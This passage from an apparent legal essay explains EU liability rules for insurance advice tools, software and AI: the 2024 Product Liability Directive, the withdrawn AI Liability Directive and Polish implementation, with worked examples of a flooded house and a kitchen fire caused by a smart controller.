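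The economic objection to liability is that it would raise premiums or discourage insurers from offering useful tools. Suppose an insurer sells 100,000 home policies, and its tool wrongly omits flood cover from one in 1,000. Each year, one in 100 of the affected houses has a €40,000 flood. That is an average of one uninsured flood a year, and compensating the owner would cost 40 cents per policy. If the tool makes the mistake in one policy out of 20, the cost rises to €2 million a year, or €20 per policy.

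Without liability, the flooded households would bear those losses themselves. Spreading them across all customers seems preferable, especially as only the insurer can reduce the error rate. But the averages don't show how concentrated the claims could be. Human advisers make scattered mistakes, whereas one bad setting could affect every customer in a river valley, and one flood could hit them all. A small distributor might not survive the claims. Compulsory liability insurance is one answer, and Paleczna-Zgonina notes that Polish brokers had to carry it under the law before the current Act.

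Sellers could also avoid liability by personalising less, or by making customers assemble their own policies. The proposed warnings would partly address this. Tereszkiewicz and Południak-Gierz accept that the law should not overly restrict new technology, and they leave open what form the liability should take. They give no figures on how often tools fail or how sellers would respond, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

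The extent of personalisation is also in doubt. In a chapter of Poncibo and Tereszkiewicz's *European Insurance Law within the Digital Age* (2025), Marta Infantino argues that many of the feared dangers of automated personalisation are, for now, largely hypothetical in continental Europe. Infantino is more worried about mass customisation and the replacement of human contact with robots. A standard online questionnaire can also omit flood cover, but the customer's claim would then depend on the duty to match the contract to their needs.

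### AI rules and supervisors' guidance

EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) applies these duties to AI. It relies on Articles 17 and 20 of the Insurance Distribution Directive, and on Article 25, which requires businesses that design insurance products to identify a target market and check that each product suits it. The Opinion explains to national supervisors what they should expect on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, fairness and human oversight. In its announcement, EIOPA (2025) stated that existing insurance law covers AI systems and that the Opinion creates no new requirements.

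Ryan and Lenihan point out in *Integrating AI Systems* that, under the Opinion, insurers are responsible for the AI systems they use, however those systems were developed. This resembles the 2021 paper's answer on defective tools from outside suppliers, but responsibility to a supervisor is different from liability to a customer. A supervisor could make Ewa's insurer correct its tool without getting Ewa her €39,880. The Opinion's record-keeping expectations might help her indirectly if she could use the records to show why the tool omitted flood cover.

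The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements for insurance on systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. These requirements do not apply to a tool that recommends home insurance. The Act also requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, but it does not give customers a right to compensation for an unsuitable policy.

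Since 19 June 2026, new EU rules on financial contracts made at a distance have required clearer information before the sale, restricted manipulative website design, and let customers withdraw from many contracts within a short period. The right to withdraw helps someone who reads the policy and notices the gap in time, but Ewa discovered hers after four months, when the house had already flooded.

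## What does EU product liability law cover when software or AI causes loss?

The EU wrote its 1985 product liability rules with physical goods in mind. Suppose Marek buys a smart heating controller, and in its second winter a software update from the manufacturer disables the temperature cut-off. A heater stays on all night and sets fire to the kitchen. This case is harder under the 1985 rules than one involving an ordinary physical defect, because the controller was sound when Marek bought it, it was uncertain how far the rules covered software, and he cannot inspect the code.

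Tereszkiewicz has no known publications on product liability, the AI Liability Directive or autonomous machines. The Jagiellonian University's list of his selected works, which runs to 2020, includes none, and his known later writings are about insurance.

### What the experts proposed in 2019

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies thought that national laws already gave victims of new technology at least basic protection. But it was concerned that these victims might be less protected than if a person or an older machine had caused the same harm. For example, a patient can claim compensation from a hospital for a surgeon's mistake, but perhaps not for an unforeseeable malfunction in a surgical robot.

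The group's boldest proposal was strict liability for the operator, meaning whoever controls the risk of using a technology and benefits from it. A driverless car may have two operators. The owner decides when and where to travel, while a company supplies the maps, updates the software and decides when the car needs maintenance. The experts would hold liable the operator with more control over the risk, and they wanted legislatures to settle in advance who that was. They limited the proposal to technology that can typically cause significant harm, which for the time being meant mainly vehicles, drones and heavier robots in public spaces. A passer-by hit by a transport robot that had left its factory could claim from the factory without proving carelessness. Smart home appliances would normally be exempt, so the rule would not have helped Marek's neighbours if the fire had spread.

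Other users of technology would be liable only for fault, such as choosing the wrong system or failing to monitor it. But the experts wanted a business that used a machine in place of a human helper to be liable for the machine as it would be for the helper. National laws on liability for helpers vary. In Poland, an employer is strictly liable for a subordinate's fault, but someone who hires an independent helper can avoid liability by choosing the helper carefully.

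A machine cannot be careless, so courts would need another standard. The experts did not reach a final view, but they leaned towards comparing the machine with a human until machines become safer than humans, and after that with other available machines. A surgical robot that makes a cut twice as long as a surgeon's would clearly fail the comparison. If its cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots would make, the question is whether the hospital should have bought a better robot.

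The experts wanted a producer to remain liable after the sale for as long as it controlled updates. This would include liability for harm caused by a bad update or by the lack of a necessary one.

The experts also wanted to make proof easier, because finding an error in a smoke detector's software takes an expert, while a bad wire may be visible. Victims would still generally have to prove what caused their harm, but producers would have to make their machines record their operation where this was proportionate. If the record was missing or the defendant withheld it, the court would presume whatever the record should have helped to prove. A breach of safety rules could also shift the burden of proof. In another of the experts' examples, a retailer's delivery robot injures a pedestrian and nobody knows why. The robot may have been defective, missed an update or carried too much, or teenagers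 may have jumped on it. If the causes within the retailer's sphere were much more likely than the others, the retailer would have to show that none of them caused the injury.

The experts saw no need to make machines legal persons. A car that owed damages could pay them only with money someone else provided. If that money fell short, victims would pursue the people behind the car anyway, and if it was enough, making the car a legal person would have made no real difference.

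### Criticism of the report

Legal scholars have objected that "AI and other emerging digital technologies" is too broad a category for a single set of liability rules. They would regulate each kind of application separately, as the EU has done with drones. They also call the distinction between high and low risk circular, because the experts never specified how severe or frequent the harm must be. A doctor who used diagnostic software might not learn which standard applied until a patient sued. The critics also see no reason to treat private places differently from public ones, since a smart-home application could burn down a house and kill the guests.

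That example is very close to Marek's fire, and it shows a weakness in the experts' exemption for stationary robots. They exempted these robots partly because few people are near them and those people usually have other protection, such as a contract or a workplace scheme, but a dinner guest may have neither. Separate rules for each application also have a drawback, though, because a victim whose machine is not on the list would have to rely on the general law.

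The critics also doubt that access to records would help people with small claims, who would still have to pay an engineer to interpret them. They would prefer the law to presume the defect and the causal link, and let the producer disprove them. They worry that making operators liable alongside producers would leave victims unsure whom to sue. The point about cost is more persuasive, because extra defendants can complicate a case but also protect the victim if one of them is insolvent. The experts had proposed joint liability for businesses that supply parts of a single system when the victim cannot show which part failed.

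The critics agree with the experts in rejecting legal personality for most machines, but would not rule it out for all of them. They suggest that a registered entity with its own capital and insurance could sometimes give victims one obvious party to sue, as a company does.

### How the new directive treats software

In its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the EU adopted many of the proposals about producers. It did not create strict liability for operators or a rule for machines that replace human helpers.

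The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) now expressly treats software as a product. Its preamble explains that this applies whether a program runs on a device or in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of an e-book. They also exclude free and open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the software's defects.

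A digital service can count as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. If Marek's controller gets its instructions from the manufacturer's cloud service, a fault in that service counts as a fault in the controller. Internet access is not a component, but a controller that becomes dangerous when the connection drops could still be defective.

Manufacturers can generally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and this was within their control. A manufacturer that can still send updates remains in control of the product, so the manufacturer of Marek's controller cannot escape liability by proving that it was sound in the shop. If a hacker had exploited a vulnerability that the manufacturer should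 have fixed, the hacker's part in the fire would not reduce the manufacturer's liability. Marek's own fault could reduce it, for instance if he had ignored a safety update.

The directive still judges a product by the safety expected of it, but also by any safety that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's cybersecurity, its effects in combination with other products, and any ability to keep learning after the sale. Warnings alone cannot make a dangerous product safe. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

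According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. Yet the directive keeps the development risk defence, which protects a manufacturer if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The 2019 experts wanted to deny this defence to producers who could predict that unforeseen developments might occur, as producers of many learning systems can. Courts will have to decide whether a manufacturer that knew its system might behave unexpectedly can claim that the resulting defect was undiscoverable. Member states can exclude the defence under certain conditions.

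### Evidence and damage

Marek still bears the burden of proof, but once he has shown that his claim is plausible, he can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which partly answers the critics' objection about the cost of reading technical records.

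The court presumes that the controller was defective if the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, or if Marek proves either an obvious malfunction in ordinary use or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. If the controller is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

If a case is still excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, particularly because it is technically complex, Marek only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely contributed to the fire. He does not have to explain how the AI works or why it makes his case difficult. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions, so the change falls short of the full reversal of the burden of proof that the experts favoured in difficult cases.

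The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally, and damage to property other than the defective product itself and property used only for work. Victims can recover all material losses that result from this damage, including income lost because of an injury. They cannot claim under the directive for pure economic loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination alone.

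Victims have three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission sent the European Parliament and Council a second proposal, for an AI Liability Directive. It cited a survey in which businesses that planned to use AI but had not yet started named liability for damage as the leading external obstacle (43%). The draft dealt with non-contractual liability, especially fault liability, as Bieda, Flisak and colleagues (2024) discuss in *O potrzebie dostosowania pozaumownej odpowiedzialności cywilnej do sztucznej inteligencji*.

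Suppose an employer uses an AI system to screen job applicants, ignores the instructions for supervising it, and unlawfully rejects someone because of her ethnic origin. The new Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination. Under the 2022 proposal, a court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about the system, because recruitment is a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act. If the applicant proved the employer's fault and showed that it had probably influenced the system's decision, the court could have presumed that the fault caused the decision. She would still have had to prove that the decision harmed her, and national law would have determined which losses she could recover.

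The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. Fault claims over AI therefore remain subject to national rules on proof, which differ widely, as the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies had pointed out. Common law countries require a probability above 50%, while most civil law systems traditionally require near certainty. A claimant whose account is 60% likely to be true could win in Ireland and lose in much of the rest of the EU. *Liability for Harm Resulting from the Operation of Artificial Intelligence* lists autonomy, constant adaptation, limited predictability and lack of transparency among the main difficulties in establishing liability. National courts have to deal with these in fault cases without the proposed rules.

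### What Poland has to change

Member states must implement the new Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026. Poland put the 1985 rules into its Civil Code, which defines a product as a movable thing and things as material objects. The Code also counts electricity and animals as products, but not software. Under the Code, a producer is not liable for dangerous properties that appear after the sale, unless their cause was already present in the product. Marek's faulty update came after the sale, so this provision would be a serious obstacle to his claim.

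Psychological harm requires less change to Polish law. The directive covers conditions that affect a victim's general state of health and could need treatment, so a diagnosed trauma disorder after the fire could qualify, but ordinary distress would not. The Polish Civil Code already provides compensation for a "disturbance of health" (*rozstrój zdrowia*), which is broad enough to include mental illness, and allows courts to award money for the suffering it causes. Poland could not limit such claims to people who also had physical injuries, because the directive does not let member states offer less protection than it requires.

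If Poland implements the directive late, Marek cannot simply invoke it against the manufacturer. Polish courts would have to interpret the Civil Code in line with the directive as far as possible, but they might not be able to treat a later update as a cause already present in the controller. Marek might then have to seek compensation from the Polish state for failing to implement the directive.

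### An invented comparison: the burnt kitchen and the missing flood cover

Neither Tereszkiewicz nor the 2019 experts made this comparison, which assumes that the new rules apply to both cases. Marek's kitchen costs €18,000 to repair, he spends €1,500 on a hotel while the house is uninhabitable, and a new controller costs €200. He can claim €19,500 from the manufacturer, which includes the hotel bill because it results from the damage to his property. He has to claim the €200 for the controller from the shop.

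Ewa lost €39,880 because her insurer's automated tool left flood cover out of her policy. The tool is software and therefore a product. If the insurer developed it for its own use, the insurer is also its manufacturer. But Ewa lost an insurance payment, which is pure economic loss.

The test for a defect also fits poorly, because it concerns a product's safety, not how well it works. A smoke alarm that fails to sound can be defective because its purpose is to prevent damage, whereas insurance pays for damage afterwards.

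Whether the directive covers a loss depends on the type of loss, not the technology that caused it. If Marek's update had only doubled his heating bill, he would have had no claim under the directive, however bad the code was. But if the insurer's app had wiped Ewa's family photographs, she could have claimed the cost of recovering them.

The AI Liability Directive would probably not have helped Ewa much. Recommending home insurance is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the directive's disclosure rules would not have applied. She would also have had to prove fault, and her country's law would have had to allow compensation for pure economic loss outside contract.

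Ewa therefore has to rely on contract law and the insurer's duties when selling the policy, both of which the new Product Liability Directive leaves intact. She can seek compensation under these rules, but she lacks some of Marek's advantages. A manufacturer cannot use a contract term to exclude its liability to Marek. Contracts often limit liability for breach, although consumer law may invalidate unfair limits. Marek can also use the directive to obtain the manufacturer's software records, while Ewa's access to the insurer's records depends mainly on national procedure, even though her loss is about twice as large.
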